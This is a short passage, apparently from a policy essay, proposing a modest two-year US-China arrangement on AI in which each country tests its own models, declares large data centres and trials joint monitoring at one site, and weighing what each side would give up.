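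Washington could avoid some of this by asking for less at first. It might sign a two-year statement under which each country tests its own models before release, declares its largest commercial data centres and lets engineers from both countries try out monitoring at one site on its territory. Commerce would need the companies' cooperation, and Defense could keep its own sites closed. Neither department would have to accept a ceiling. Beijing would get little protection against an American military project and no extra chips, so it might sign only because it too would be giving up little.
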